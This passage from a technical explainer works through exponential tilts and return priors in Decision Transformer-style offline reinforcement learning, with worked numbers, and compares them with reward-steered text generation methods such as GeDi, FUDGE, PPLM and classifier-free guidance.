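In the graph example, 25% of the random walks from the current node moved to node B. The average weight was 2.70 over all these walks and 4.68 over those that moved to B. By the formula, the induced policy moves to B with probability 0.25 × 4.68 / 2.70, or 43%, which matches the result we found earlier by summing over returns.

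If the factor is 1 at every return, both averages are 1 and π(a|h) = μ(a|h), so the agent reproduces the data policy. If the data policy never takes some action, the induced policy never takes it either, however good it is. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026), which derives a policy of this form from control as inference, presents this restriction as an advantage because a model's estimates for actions outside the data are unreliable. The formula averages w(R) rather than R, so the policy can favor an action with a small chance of a very high return over one with a better average return.

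The program applies the factor again at every step. With an exponential tilt, this does not count the evidence any additional times. After the agent earns a reward r, the total return of every possible continuation includes the same r, so the common factor exp(βr) cancels. Tilting the remaining return is then the same as tilting the return of the whole episode. The linear weight from the graph does not have this property. At the start, it favors a three-step path over a ten-step path by 8 to 1. If both paths begin with the same move, they have two and nine steps left after it, and their weights are 9 and 2, so the ratio falls to 4.5 to 1.

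Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact conditioning on success never lowers the probability of success. The theorem applies to agents that imitate the actions taken in successful episodes, where each episode either succeeds or fails. If "success" means "expert" and the expert likelihood is exponential, the resulting policy is the same as ours. The guarantee then covers only the probability of being judged "expert", so the average return could still fall.

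The gain can also be tiny. In Russo's example, an agent chooses between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the data policy picks each equally often. After conditioning on success, the agent picks the better option 50.5% of the time, which raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always picking the better option would raise it to 50.5%. At each step, the relative gain from reweighting one choice equals the variance of the success rates across actions, divided by the square of their average. When the actions in the data have similar results, the policy hardly changes.

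These results assume that the network has learned the exact probabilities. They also treat p(R|h) as a forecast under the data policy, although the agent will play better than that policy.

### The Atari results

Lee and colleagues trained their largest model, with 200 million parameters, on 4.1 billion steps of recorded play from 41 games. To compare scores across games, they set random play at 0% and a human player at 100%, then took the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The model scored 126%, while the play it learned from scored 101%. In 2022 this was a notable result for a single network trained only on recordings, though networks trained on one game at a time still did better.

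They trained this model only once, but trained a smaller one, with 40 million parameters, five times from different random starting points. The smaller model averaged 95%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the larger model varies about as much, chance in training is unlikely to explain its 25-point lead over the data.

The comparison with behaviour cloning is the closest the paper comes to testing the added factor. The Decision Transformer beats cloning in 35 games according to the raw scores in the supplement, but in 31 according to the main text, and the paper does not explain the difference. Some of the wins are large (5,174 against 1,176 in Seaquest, 291 against 186 in Breakout), and others are negligible (101.5 against 101.0 in Amidar). Cloning won in six games, including Bank Heist and Carnival.

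In theory, cloning is the same as setting κ to 0, since both reproduce the data policy. But Lee and colleagues removed the returns from the cloning model's training sequences, so it never learned to predict them or to tell good play from bad by its outcome. They suggest that predicting returns and rewards helps a network learn useful representations. If so, the Decision Transformer might have played better than the clone even with κ = 0. The Decision Transformer also used a cutoff on unlikely returns, which the clone did not need.

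Lee and colleagues retrained the 40-million-parameter models on only the best 10% of episodes from each game. Cloning improved, but the Decision Transformer trained on all the data still did better, so its advantage over cloning does not come only from the clone's exposure to bad play. But this experiment also compares separately trained networks, so it cannot show how much of the advantage comes from κ.

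A direct test of the tilt would run the trained Decision Transformer with several values of κ, including 0. This would require no new training, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports such a test. All the experiments with the tilt used κ = 10. The supplement mentions a search for good settings on the smaller model but does not list the values of κ it covered. It adds that choosing the highest of many sampled returns worked similarly well. The 2022 results therefore show that the whole system, including the tilt, beats cloning in most games, but they do not isolate the tilt's effect. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* later reran the model as a baseline for a different way of setting targets.

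## What the exponent does

The exponent sets how much weight the added factor has relative to the model's forecast. Chen and colleagues used only the tenth power on their graph, and Lee and colleagues used only κ = 10 on Atari. We can work out from the formula alone how other values would change the target returns that the agent samples. Experiments are needed to find out whether the agent then behaves better, and two later studies tested this by varying the exponent.

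### The trade-off behind the tilt

Recall that the tilted forecast q* is the best compromise between a high average return and a small KL divergence from the model's forecast p. It maximises

J(q) = Σ_R q(R) · R − (1/β) · KL(q‖p)

If Z(β) is the sum of p(R) · exp(βR) over all returns, we can write the same quantity as

J(q) = (1/β) · log Z(β) − (1/β) · KL(q‖q*)

The last term is zero when q equals q*, so the highest possible value of J is (1/β) · log Z(β).

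J subtracts 1/β points of return for each unit of divergence. With κ = 10 and a range of 120 points, β is 1/12, so each unit subtracts 12 points. In the earlier Atari example, the model assigned returns of 10, 40 and 70 probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The tilt raises the average target from 25 to 62.4 points but creates a divergence of 1.41, which subtracts 17 points and leaves J at 45.4. Leaving the forecast unchanged would give a J of 25. Always setting the target to 70 would give 42.4, because the larger divergence penalty outweighs the higher average.

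### Where the exponent has an effect

The total Z(β) also shows how fast the average target rises. The derivative of log Z(β) with respect to β is

Σ_R R · p(R) · exp(βR) / Z(β)

which is the average return under the tilted forecast. Differentiating again gives

Σ_R R² · q*(R) − (Σ_R R · q*(R))²

which is the variance of the tilted forecast. The average target therefore rises with β at a rate equal to the variance. A variance cannot be negative, so a larger exponent never lowers the average target. It can still lower the return that the agent actually achieves.

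In the Atari example, the targets change with κ as follows.

| κ | Probability of 10 | Probability of 40 | Probability of 70 | Average target | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25.0 | 405 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 32.8 | 522 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 46.5 | 529 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 62.4 | 227 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 69.4 | 18 |

Since β is κ/120, the average rises by the variance divided by 120 for each unit of κ. This rate is 3.4 points at κ = 0 and 0.15 points at κ = 20, where almost all the probability is on 70.

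The exponent has the most effect at moments after which the recorded episodes had very different returns. If the model is certain of the return, the exponent changes nothing. When the forecast is a normal distribution, the tilt moves it up by β times its variance. With β = 1/12, a forecast with a standard deviation of 5 points moves up by about 2 points, and one with a standard deviation of 20 points moves up by about 33.

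The same reasoning applies to the return prior from the graph. Raising w(R) to the power n is the same as multiplying by exp(n · log w(R)), so it is a tilt that scores each return by log w(R). As n increases, the average score rises at a rate equal to the score's variance. The average return also rises, as long as w(R) increases with R.

### From zero to infinity

When β = 0, the forecast is unchanged, and an agent that samples from it imitates the data policy. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the highest return that has nonzero probability. If the forecast were just a tally of recorded episodes, this would be the highest return recorded from the current situation.

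A neural network's forecast behaves differently at this limit because the usual output layer gives every option a probability above zero. With a large enough β, an Atari agent that samples from the full tilted forecast would target a return of 100 at every moment of every game. The forecast would have no influence, and the rule would amount to a fixed target that is too high.

*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) describes the same trade-off for language models that reason step by step. There, the tilt applies to a whole chain of reasoning, and R is the score a separate reward model gives that chain. A small exponent preserves the model's original distribution, and a large one heavily favours high-scoring chains.

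Other methods estimate the best achievable return without using an extreme exponent. *Reinformer* (2024) trains the network to predict the maximum return directly and then an action for it. Wu and colleagues also estimate a maximum, but they use it to decide how much of the agent's history to give the network. They still sample the target from a tilted forecast because they consider their estimate of the maximum conservative.

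Some programs always take the return with the highest reweighted probability instead of sampling, so the chosen return changes in jumps as κ increases. In the Atari example, such a program would choose 10 until κ reaches 2.8, 40 until κ reaches 4.4, and 70 after that. At κ = 0 it would choose 10 every time, although four in ten of the recorded episodes had higher returns. An exponent of zero therefore reproduces the data policy only if the program samples.

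### Power factors and exponential factors

The power prior and the exponential tilt both favour high returns, but the strength of that preference varies differently across returns. For the graph, the power prior weighted a path of k steps by (11 − k)^10. It therefore favoured nine steps over ten by 1,024 to 1 (2^10), but one step over two by only about 2.9 to 1 ((10/9)^10).

An exponential tilt gives the same ratio for every step saved. The table compares the power prior with an exponential tilt that has the same total strength between one step and ten.

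| Comparison | Power prior, exponent 10 | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 steps over 10 | 1,024 | 12.9 |
| 7 steps over 8 | 17.8 | 12.9 |
| 5 steps over 6 | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| 3 steps over 4 | 3.8 | 12.9 |
| 1 step over 2 | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| 1 step over 10 | 10 billion | 10 billion |

The power prior almost rules out the longest paths, but the choice among short ones depends largely on the forecast. Suppose the model gives a two-step path four times the probability of a one-step path, and no other path is possible. The agent then asks for one step 42% of the time under the power prior and 76% of the time under the exponential tilt. Chen and colleagues did not report a comparison of the two shapes, so we don't know which would have found shorter paths.

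The two factors also respond differently to adding or multiplying by a constant. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change an exponential tilt, because the constant cancels when we normalize, but it does change the power prior. For example, if the longest allowed walk were 20 steps, the weight would be 21 − k, and the preference for one step over ten would drop from ten billion to about 395 with the same exponent. Multiplying every weight by a constant leaves the power prior unchanged, while multiplying every return by a constant changes an exponential tilt a great deal.

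### The same κ in different games

The Atari model uses κ = 10 over a range of 120 points, from −20 to 100, so each extra point of return multiplies the factor by exp(1/12), or 1.087. Across the full range, the factor increases about 22,000-fold. In a game whose recorded returns span only 10 points, the factor for the best episode is 2.3 times the factor for the worst.

Suppose half the recorded episodes in a game are bad and half are good. If their returns differ by 120 points, the agent almost always selects the good return. If they differ by 10 points, it still selects the bad one 30% of the time. Freeway is a real game with a short range of returns. Good play scores about 30, so the reweighting favors a perfect run over one with no crossings by a factor of about 12.

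Lee and colleagues reduced the differences between games by converting every reward to −1, 0 or 1. The return then counts scoring events, whether each is worth 10 points or 1,000. But some games have many more scoring events than others. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* points out that all the games share the same upper end of 100, which some never reach in the data. The highest recorded return in Time Pilot, for example, is far below 100.

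The problem is worse if the formula doesn't divide by a range, as in the version exp(κR) that Wu and colleagues use. Switching the reward from dollars to cents then raises the ratio between any two returns' weights to the hundredth power, so κ has to change with the unit.

If we divided by each game's own range instead of a shared one, κ = 10 would weight the best return 22,000 times as heavily as the worst in every game. We would need a reliable lowest and highest return for each game, because a single episode with an unusually high return would stretch the range and weaken the tilt for all the others.

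### Small errors in the forecast

The forecast limits the exponent's effect because each return's forecast probability is multiplied by its weight. With an exponential tilt, a return D points higher than another becomes the more probable of the two only if its forecast probability is more than exp(−βD) times the other's, so an unlikely return needs a large advantage in points.

This protection depends on the forecast being accurate for very rare returns. In the worked example from the graph, the model gave paths of three, five, eight and ten steps the probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. Suppose it also gives a probability of 0.001 to a one-step path, which is impossible because no edge leads directly to the goal. Its weight is 10^10, so its probability times its weight is 10 million. The same products for the other four paths add up to about 63 million. The agent would therefore target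 the one-step path about 14% of the time.

| Exponent | Share of targets on the impossible path |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 63% |

At an exponent of 20, the error determines most of the agent's targets. Without the error, the agent would have targeted three steps 99% of the time.

The Atari tilt has the same weakness. If the model gives a return of 20 a probability of 0.999 and a return of 100 a probability of 0.001, κ = 10 raises the probability of the higher return to 44%. The error can also be spread over many values. If the model gives a probability of 0.00001 to each of the returns from 21 to 100, those 80 values together make up about 9% of the targets.

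Training does little to prevent such errors. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the return that occurred, so wrongly putting 0.001 on an impossible return adds only about 0.001 to the loss. The network can therefore do very well by this measure and still be too inaccurate for a strong tilt.

*Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* gives evidence of this from the released Atari model. For two games, the paper compares the returns in recorded episodes with the tilted forecast at the start of play. The tilt could select targets between 60 and 100, although none of the recorded episodes had a return in that range. The untilted forecasts were also inaccurate. In Breakout, the network gave low returns more probability than their share of the data. The comparison used recordings of only one of the two agents the network had trained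 on, so the other agent may have reached some of the missing returns.

One remedy is to remove improbable returns before applying the factor. Lee and colleagues may have used their cutoff this way, but if their program applied the factor first, an exaggerated error could still pass the cutoff.

Their alternative to κ is to take the highest of several sampled returns, which doesn't depend on the unit of reward. They drew 128 samples at each step, so a mistaken return with a probability of 0.001 would appear at least once about 12% of the time. However, they also flattened the forecast before sampling, by raising each probability to the power 0.75 and rescaling. In the example with returns of 20 and 100, this raises that chance to about 51%, close to the 44% under κ = 10, so the method is no safer against small errors in this case.

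A target set by a quantile is less sensitive to the unit of reward and to small errors in the predicted probabilities than one set by an exponent. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) describes a system that decides which notifications to send users. Its network predicts quantiles of the future return, and the operator chooses which quantile to use as the target. At the 95% level, the target is the return that 95% of outcomes would not exceed. Changing the unit of reward scales the target by the same factor, and a probability of 0.001 wrongly assigned to the top of the range usually barely moves it.

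### Four goals and simulated robots

*Implicit Offline Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning* (Piché, Pardiñas et al., 2022) tested several strengths of the exponential tilt. Its network scores every combination of action and return for the current state, rather than predicting a return first and then an action. A search then looks for the combination with the highest p(a,R|s) · exp(βR).

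The first experiment used a simulated room with a goal in each corner. The goals give rewards of −1, −1/4, 1/2 and 1, and the recorded behaviour visits them equally often, so only a quarter of the demonstrations are optimal. The learned policy also visited the goals equally often when β = 0, but with a larger β it headed for the best goal from most of the room.

The stronger setting is 3 in the paper's text but 5 in the figure's label. The agent takes the target with the highest product, so where all four goals are equally likely, any β above zero selects the best one if the forecast is exact. If the agent sampled its targets instead, the best goal would get 80% of them at a strength of 3 and 92% at 5. Under the actual rule, the exact strength should matter only near the other corners, where most recorded episodes probably continued to the nearest goal.

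The robot experiments are more informative. They used the same three simulated robots as Chen and colleagues, with data that mixed medium and expert skill. A score of 100 again means expert performance. The column for a strength of 0 gives the results for behaviour cloning with the same type of network.

| Robot | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Effect of raising the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 51.4 | 93.5 | Large improvement |
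| Walker | 97.8 | 107.2 | Slight improvement, then little change |
| Hopper | 91.4 | 101.6 | Improvement, then a fall below strength 0 |

From the variance formula, we would expect the levelling-off for Walker once most of the probability is on the highest returns. The formula cannot explain the fall for Hopper, because it describes only the targets. Piché and colleagues conclude that asking for the highest return in the data does not solve some tasks.

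The return is the average future reward, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A strength of 1 therefore favours the best return over the worst by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. This mild tilt, equivalent to κ = 2, nearly doubled the HalfCheetah score.

Another version first picks a return and then an action, as a Decision Transformer does. It used a strength of 10, which favours the best return over the worst by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million. On most of the robot tasks, it did about as well as a similar model whose targets other researchers had set by hand. On the mixed-skill data, both scored 92.2 for HalfCheetah, but for Hopper the tilted version scored 91.1 and the model with hand-set targets scored 101.7.

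Piché and colleagues chose these strengths by running the agents, then trained new networks for the final scores. They report that a strength of 1 works for all tasks without a substantial loss, but their results contain some sizeable gaps. On one simulated kitchen task, a strength of 1 scored 65.4 and the best strength scored 78.8. Each score comes from only three training runs, so some of this gap may be luck from picking the best of several settings.

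### Five text games

In *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments*, Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) used the tilt on adventure games in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. They fine-tuned a language model on five difficult games together. At each step, the model writes a target return as a number, then a command.

The training data came from one complete human solution for each game. A program followed the solution for part of its length, from 0% to 95%, and then took 100 random steps. Repeating this with different random seeds produced 1,005 episodes per game, and only one of them reached the maximum score.

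The researchers ran the kind of test that the Atari study lacked. They kept the trained model fixed and changed only the exponent, α, trying values of 0, 1, 10 and 20. For comparison, they also ran the model with a target of 100% of the maximum score and subtracted each reward from that target as the game went on.

The scores approached those of the model with the hand-set target as α increased, and Gontier and colleagues describe α = 20, but not α = 10, as "on par" with it. With either value, the model beat both a model that imitated only the human solutions and earlier agents, which had learned by playing the games. A second experiment with 33 games showed the same pattern.

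These results are good evidence that the tilt itself has an effect, since nothing else changed between the runs. But the comparison with α = 0 probably exaggerates the tilt's advantage over behaviour cloning. The program selects the return with the highest reweighted probability, so at α = 0 it always targets the most common return. If it had sampled its targets instead, some would have been higher.

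Matching the hand-set target also does not mean the agent played well. With α = 10 and the standard definition of return, it averaged 26.7% of the maximum scores. Other definitions did better on the five games with the same exponent. For example, using the episode's final score as the target, without subtracting rewards already earned, gave 36.6%.

It is unclear what scale α acts on. For training, the researchers converted every return to a whole percentage of its game's maximum score, so the model learned to write numbers from 0 to 100 for every game. Preparing the training data therefore required knowing each maximum score, although the program does not need those scores to play.

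The formula in the paper is p(g) · exp(αg), where g is the target, but it is unclear from the paper whether the program converts g back to a fraction first. If g is a fraction between 0 and 1, then α = 10 multiplies a target's weight by 1.105 for each percentage point and by 22,000 over the whole range, the same as κ = 10 in the Atari model. If g is a whole number from 0 to 100, then even α = 1 multiplies the weight by 2.7 per point, so a target 20 points higher would end up with more weight even if it were 400 million times less likely under p(g).

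The results fit the fraction better, because on the scale of whole numbers α = 1 would already be close to the limit of infinite α, and raising it to 10 or 20 should have made little difference.

With that assumption, we can compare the published exponents by calculating how strongly each favours the best possible return over the worst.

| Rule | Published exponent | Equivalent κ | Best return over worst | How the program picks the target |
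|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, graph | 10 | 23 | 10 billion | Samples |
| Lee and colleagues, Atari | 10 | 10 | 22,000 | Samples |
| Piché and colleagues, action and return together | 1 | 2 | 7.4 | Takes the highest |
| Piché and colleagues, return first | 10 | 20 | 485 million | Takes the highest |
| Gontier and colleagues, text games | 20 | 20 | 485 million | Takes the highest |

Three of the rules were published with an exponent of 10, but their ratios range from 22,000 to 10 billion. An exponent copied from one paper to another therefore has to be converted to the new range of returns, and even then the best value may depend on the network and how the program picks its target.

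## The analogy with controllable text generation

Controllable text generation is the task of making a language model write text with a chosen attribute, such as a positive tone or a given topic. A language model trained on the web imitates both good and bad text, much as a cloned policy imitates both good and bad play. One remedy is to multiply the model's predicted probabilities by a factor that favours the attribute, without changing the model itself.

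In their appendix, Chen and colleagues liken this remedy to their return prior and cite one work, *GeDi*, by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020). Lee and colleagues name GeDi as the inspiration for their Atari rule, and describe their own contribution as pointing out the connection between steering text and choosing expert actions.

### From control codes to discriminators

A language model writes one token at a time, each drawn from the probabilities it predicts given the text so far. To get texts with an attribute c, we would like to sample whole texts X from

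P(X|c) ∝ P(X) · P(c|X)

To get text with a chosen attribute, we could generate many texts and keep only those that have it, but this is slow when the attribute is rare. We could also train a *class-conditional* language model, with a label called a control code placed before each training text. Among text models, this is the most similar to the Decision Transformer, because the control code precedes the words as the target return precedes the actions. However, the model also learns the subject matter of its labelled texts, so one trained on labelled film reviews tends to write film reviews.

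GeDi uses a class-conditional model as a *discriminator* rather than a generator. The discriminator estimates the probability that a text has the desired attribute.

### GeDi step by step

GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that GeDi leaves unchanged, generates the text. The discriminator is a 345-million-parameter model fine-tuned on labelled text. It runs twice at every step, once with the code for the wanted attribute and once with that for its opposite, so it is in effect two language models.

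1. The large model computes the probability of every candidate for the next token.
2. The small model computes the probability of every candidate under each of the two codes.
3. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that the text belongs to the wanted class if it continues with that candidate.
4. The program multiplies the large model's probability by the class probability raised to a power ω (omega), and rescales:

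   P_new(x|text) ∝ P_LM(x|text) · P(c|text, x)^ω

5. It removes candidates with low class probabilities, chooses a token from the rest, and starts again.

An ordinary classifier would have to run once for each candidate token, and typical vocabularies have more than 20,000 tokens. GeDi needs only two passes through the small model because a language model scores all candidates at once.

Suppose we want a positive continuation of "I thought the novel was", and the small model was trained on film reviews. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both classes are equally common and the text so far is equally likely under both codes.

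| Next word | Large model | Positive code | Negative code | Class probability | Result, ω = 1 | Result, ω = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.79 | almost 1 |
| dull | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.15 | almost 0 |
| cinematic | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

Bayes' rule gives "lovely" a positive-class probability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90. Generating text directly from the positive code would produce "cinematic" 60% of the time. In GeDi this tendency cancels out, because "cinematic" is equally common in good and bad film reviews, so its class probability is 0.5.

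Krause and colleagues used ω = 30 in their main experiments. They chose their settings by reading samples and by using a separate classifier to check whether the text had the right attribute. The last column exaggerates the effect of this exponent, because GeDi also corrects for length. Before applying Bayes' rule, it raises the probability of a text of t tokens to the power α/t, where α is learned in training.

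With α = 1 and a text of 20 tokens including the new word, the class probability of "lovely" falls to 0.53 and that of "dull" rises to 0.47. With ω = 30, "lovely" then gets 92% and "dull" 6%. The factor is 27 times as large for "lovely" as for "dull" (9^(30/20)), compared with 9^30 times without the correction. In a text of 100 tokens, it would be about 1.9 times as large. Because of this correction, GeDi's exponent of 30 is not three times as strong as the tenth power that Chen and colleagues used.

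Human raters scored the tone of passages that continued the openings of book chapters, from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). GPT2-XL alone averaged 3.18. GeDi, using a small guide model trained partly as a classifier, raised the average to 3.65 when steering toward a positive tone and lowered it to 1.98 when steering toward a negative one. When the guide model wrote positive passages directly, raters said 61% resembled film reviews, compared with 2% for GeDi. In another test, a guide trained on toxic comments reduced average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, with no loss of linguistic quality.

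With the toxicity guide, some samples at first stopped mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues suggest that the guide could not confidently classify a text as non-toxic before it was finished, so the multiplied probabilities favoured ending it early. They fixed this by adding a bias towards "non-toxic".

### FUDGE and PPLM

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict directly whether an unfinished text will have the desired attribute once it is finished. In the training data, every prefix of each labelled text gets the label of the whole text. During generation, *FUDGE* takes the 200 most likely next tokens and multiplies the language model's probability for each by the classifier's probability that the finished text will have the attribute if that token comes next.

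They tested FUDGE on rhyming couplets, where it had to complete the second line with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending. It succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned class-conditional model. In one example, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables FUDGE wrote "pretty", which left one syllable for "clear".

FUDGE keeps the exponent at 1. Yang and Klein mention that a larger exponent would be trivial to use but would depart from Bayes' rule.

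Plug and Play Language Models, or PPLM, changes the generator's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, compute how the activations would have to change to make the attribute likelier, and take three to ten small steps in that direction before each token. Without further restraint the text soon becomes unrealistic, so they also penalise divergence from the original model and mix the two sets of predictions:

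P_new ∝ P_changed^γ · P_original^(1−γ)

This equals P_original · (P_changed / P_original)^γ, so γ is an exponent on the change. They found that values from 0.8 to 0.95, which slightly weaken the steering, work well. PPLM is also slow. Krause and colleagues measured it at 3.1 seconds per token, compared with 0.095 for GeDi and 0.060 for GPT2-XL alone.

### What carries over to returns

The arithmetic carries over from GeDi almost unchanged: a generator that stays as training left it, a multiplied factor and an exponent above 1.

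GeDi applies the factor to the next token, whereas a return prior applies it to a predicted outcome, and the model then generates an action that fits that outcome. A text generator that worked like a return prior would predict the star rating of the review it was about to write, shift that prediction towards five stars, and then write a review to match. It would have to be trained on texts with their ratings, whereas GeDi can steer a model trained without labels.

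A return-conditioned model supplies both the forecast and the actions, whereas GeDi needs a second network to score candidate tokens. Users can replace that network to steer towards a new attribute, or attach it to a larger generator that uses the same tokens. A single model learns its forecast and actions from the same data, which avoids mismatches such as using a guide trained on film reviews to score text from a novel.

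GeDi also *learns* its factor from labelled examples, whereas Lee and colleagues assumed theirs.

Another difference, noted by Chen and colleagues, is that work on text mostly assumes a constant class, while reward changes over time. A positive review should be positive from start to finish, but in the standard loop the target return decreases as the agent earns rewards. Text can have such countdowns too. For example, two of FUDGE's couplet classifiers take as input the number of syllables left in the line, which starts at ten and is updated as the line grows.

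The most important difference may be that a language model chooses every remaining word of its text, while an agent chooses only its actions and the environment supplies the observations and rewards.

### One token at a time or the whole sequence

GeDi and FUDGE multiply each token's probability by a factor, although the goal is a property of the whole text. The results can differ from those of reweighting whole texts. Suppose a model writes two-word reviews, and we want reviews that end in "good". The first word is "Luckily" or "Sadly" with equal probability. After "Luckily", the model writes "good" 90% of the time and "bad" 10%, and after "Sadly" the proportions are reversed.

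| Method | "Luckily good" | "Sadly good" |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight whole reviews | 90% | 10% |
| Judge each word only on the text so far | 50% | 50% |
| Forecast the ending, exponent 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Forecast the ending, exponent 2 | 98.8% | 1.2% |

Reweighting whole reviews removes those that end in "bad" and keeps the others in their original proportions. A judge that looks only at the text so far, however, accepts either opening, so the program picks each half the time. It must then write "good" as the second word, which raises the probability of "good" after "Sadly" from 10% to 100%. The program never makes "Sadly" less likely to account for how rarely a good ending followed it. Every review has the desired attribute, but half of them are "Sadly" followed by "good", which the original model seldom produced.

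A forecast of the final outcome removes the difference. Let w(X) be the factor for a finished text, and let V(text so far) be its average over all the ways the original model might finish the text. The program multiplies each token's probability by V after the token and divides by V before it. For a text of two tokens, this gives

p(x_1) · V(x_1)/V(start) · p(x_2|x_1) · V(x_1,x_2)/V(x_1) = p(X) · w(X) / V(start)

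The V(x_1) terms cancel, and V of the finished text is w(X). The same cancellation works for text of any length, so the result is exactly the original probability of the whole text times w(X). In the example, the forecasts after the two openings are 0.9 and 0.1, which restores the 90% and 10%.

The forecast has to be exact, and it has to describe how the generator being steered would continue. Yang and Klein nearly met the second condition for their couplets by training the classifiers on 10 million passages from the same GPT-2 model that they steered. GeDi's class probability is also a forecast in principle, because its labels describe whole reviews. But it forecasts how a film review would continue rather than how the generator would, and the length correction and the exponent take it further from the exact rule.

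With an exponent, the equality fails even when the forecast is perfect. Each finished review in the example has a factor of 0 or 1, and squaring these doesn't change them, so reweighting whole reviews still gives "Luckily" a 90% share. Squaring the forecasts gives 0.81 and 0.01, which raises the share to 98.8%. To apply a power n to whole texts one token at a time, we have to forecast w(X)^n, which in general is not the same as forecasting w(X) and then raising the result to the power n.

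A return prior raises the factor to a power before averaging it over the returns that followed each action, and the induced policy weights the action by that average. A rule like GeDi's instead raises the average to a power. Suppose the data contain two equally common actions. One always leads to a return with a factor of 0.5, and the other leads equally often to returns with factors of 0.9 and 0.1. The average factor is 0.5 for both, so a rule like GeDi's would choose them equally often at any exponent. With a return prior and an exponent of 10, the agent chooses the second action 99.4% of the time.

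A risky opening does little harm in text generation, because the language model can also choose the good ending. An agent can do the same in a game where every outcome is certain. In such a game, if the predictions are exact, applying an exponential tilt at each step gives the same episodes as reweighting whole recorded episodes. If chance decides the ending, the agent can't choose a good one after a risky opening.

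### Reward-guided decoding

Recent work on language models often replaces the attribute with a learned reward, such as a score for how well a text follows instructions. Programs that apply this score during generation must also choose between scoring the unfinished text and predicting the score of the finished text.

*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) steers models that describe images. It notes that a reward model may give a good partial answer a low score just because the answer breaks off mid-word. If the program scores only complete answers, it no longer steers them as they are written and only picks the best of several. The paper's strength setting, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between two rewards, one for avoiding objects that are not in the image and one for mentioning those that are. This differs from an exponent, which sets the weight of a reward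 against the original model.

A program could also complete a full answer for every candidate token and score each one, but this takes a lot of computation. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains a reward model whose scores for individual tokens add up to a score for the whole answer. Each new token then needs one pass through the generator and one through the reward model. The paper proves that such token scores can in principle produce any distribution that a whole-answer reward can produce under a KL penalty, but this does not guarantee that a trained model will find those scores.

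*SyRuP* (2026) aims to make chatbots follow their operators' instructions. It adds λ times a learned reward to the language model's score for each token. This is an exponential tilt on tokens, with the number λ playing the role of the exponent. The method considers only tokens that are already plausible under the original model, which limits the damage from the reward model's errors on strange continuations.

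*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) comes closer to the single-model design of the Decision Transformer. Its generator identifies each recommended item by a short series of codes. A small added layer uses the generator's internal features to estimate the business value of each possible next code, given the codes already chosen. The generator stays frozen while this layer is trained.

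*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) defines the value of an unfinished answer as the expected reward of the finished one. It makes forecasts of this value much more accurate by showing the forecasting model other attempts at the same question, together with their rewards. An exponential tilt requires the average of exp(βR), which also depends on how much the final reward varies, so even a perfect forecast of expected reward is not quite enough.

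### Classifier-free guidance

Image generators popularised a form of steering that needs no discriminator. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image remains. During training, the program sometimes hides the label that describes the image, so one network learns to generate both with and without a label. At run time, *classifier-free guidance* combines its two predictions at every step:

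guided = unlabelled + w · (labelled − unlabelled)

With w = 0 the label has no effect, with w = 1 the network follows it as in training, and a larger w exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the label. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(x|c) / p(x) is proportional to p(c|x), so these two predictions can replace a discriminator. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) gives the resulting distribution as approximately p(x) · p(c|x)^w.

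The guidance is only approximate for the same reason as in the two-word reviews, since a half-cleaned image is like an unfinished text. The guidance forecasts the label's probability and then raises that forecast to the power w, while the exact rule raises the probability to the power w before forecasting it. The two agree at w = 1.

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, apply guidance to actions. They start from the *advantage* A of an action, which is how much better its expected return is than the average for the same situation. They prove that a policy of the form

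π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) · f(A)^w

has an expected return at least as high as that of the data policy μ, provided f is never negative and never falls as A rises. A return prior has no such guarantee, because it can favour a gamble with a poor average return. Such a gamble cannot gain from f, which depends only on the average.

The simplest version trains the network on actions labeled 1 if the advantage is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and hides the label 10% of the time. In theory, w should make no difference, because raising 1 or 0 to a positive power doesn't change it, but a larger w often helped. This is probably because an action at the noisy intermediate steps has only some probability of being good, and raising that probability to a power does change it.

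Frans and colleagues also tested guidance on tasks where an agent must reach a given goal. Here the goal is the condition, so the method needs no estimate of advantage. With w = 0 the agent ignores the goal, and w = 1 is ordinary imitation of recordings that reached it. The table shows selected scores out of 100.

| Task | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a giant maze | 0 | 4 | 30 |
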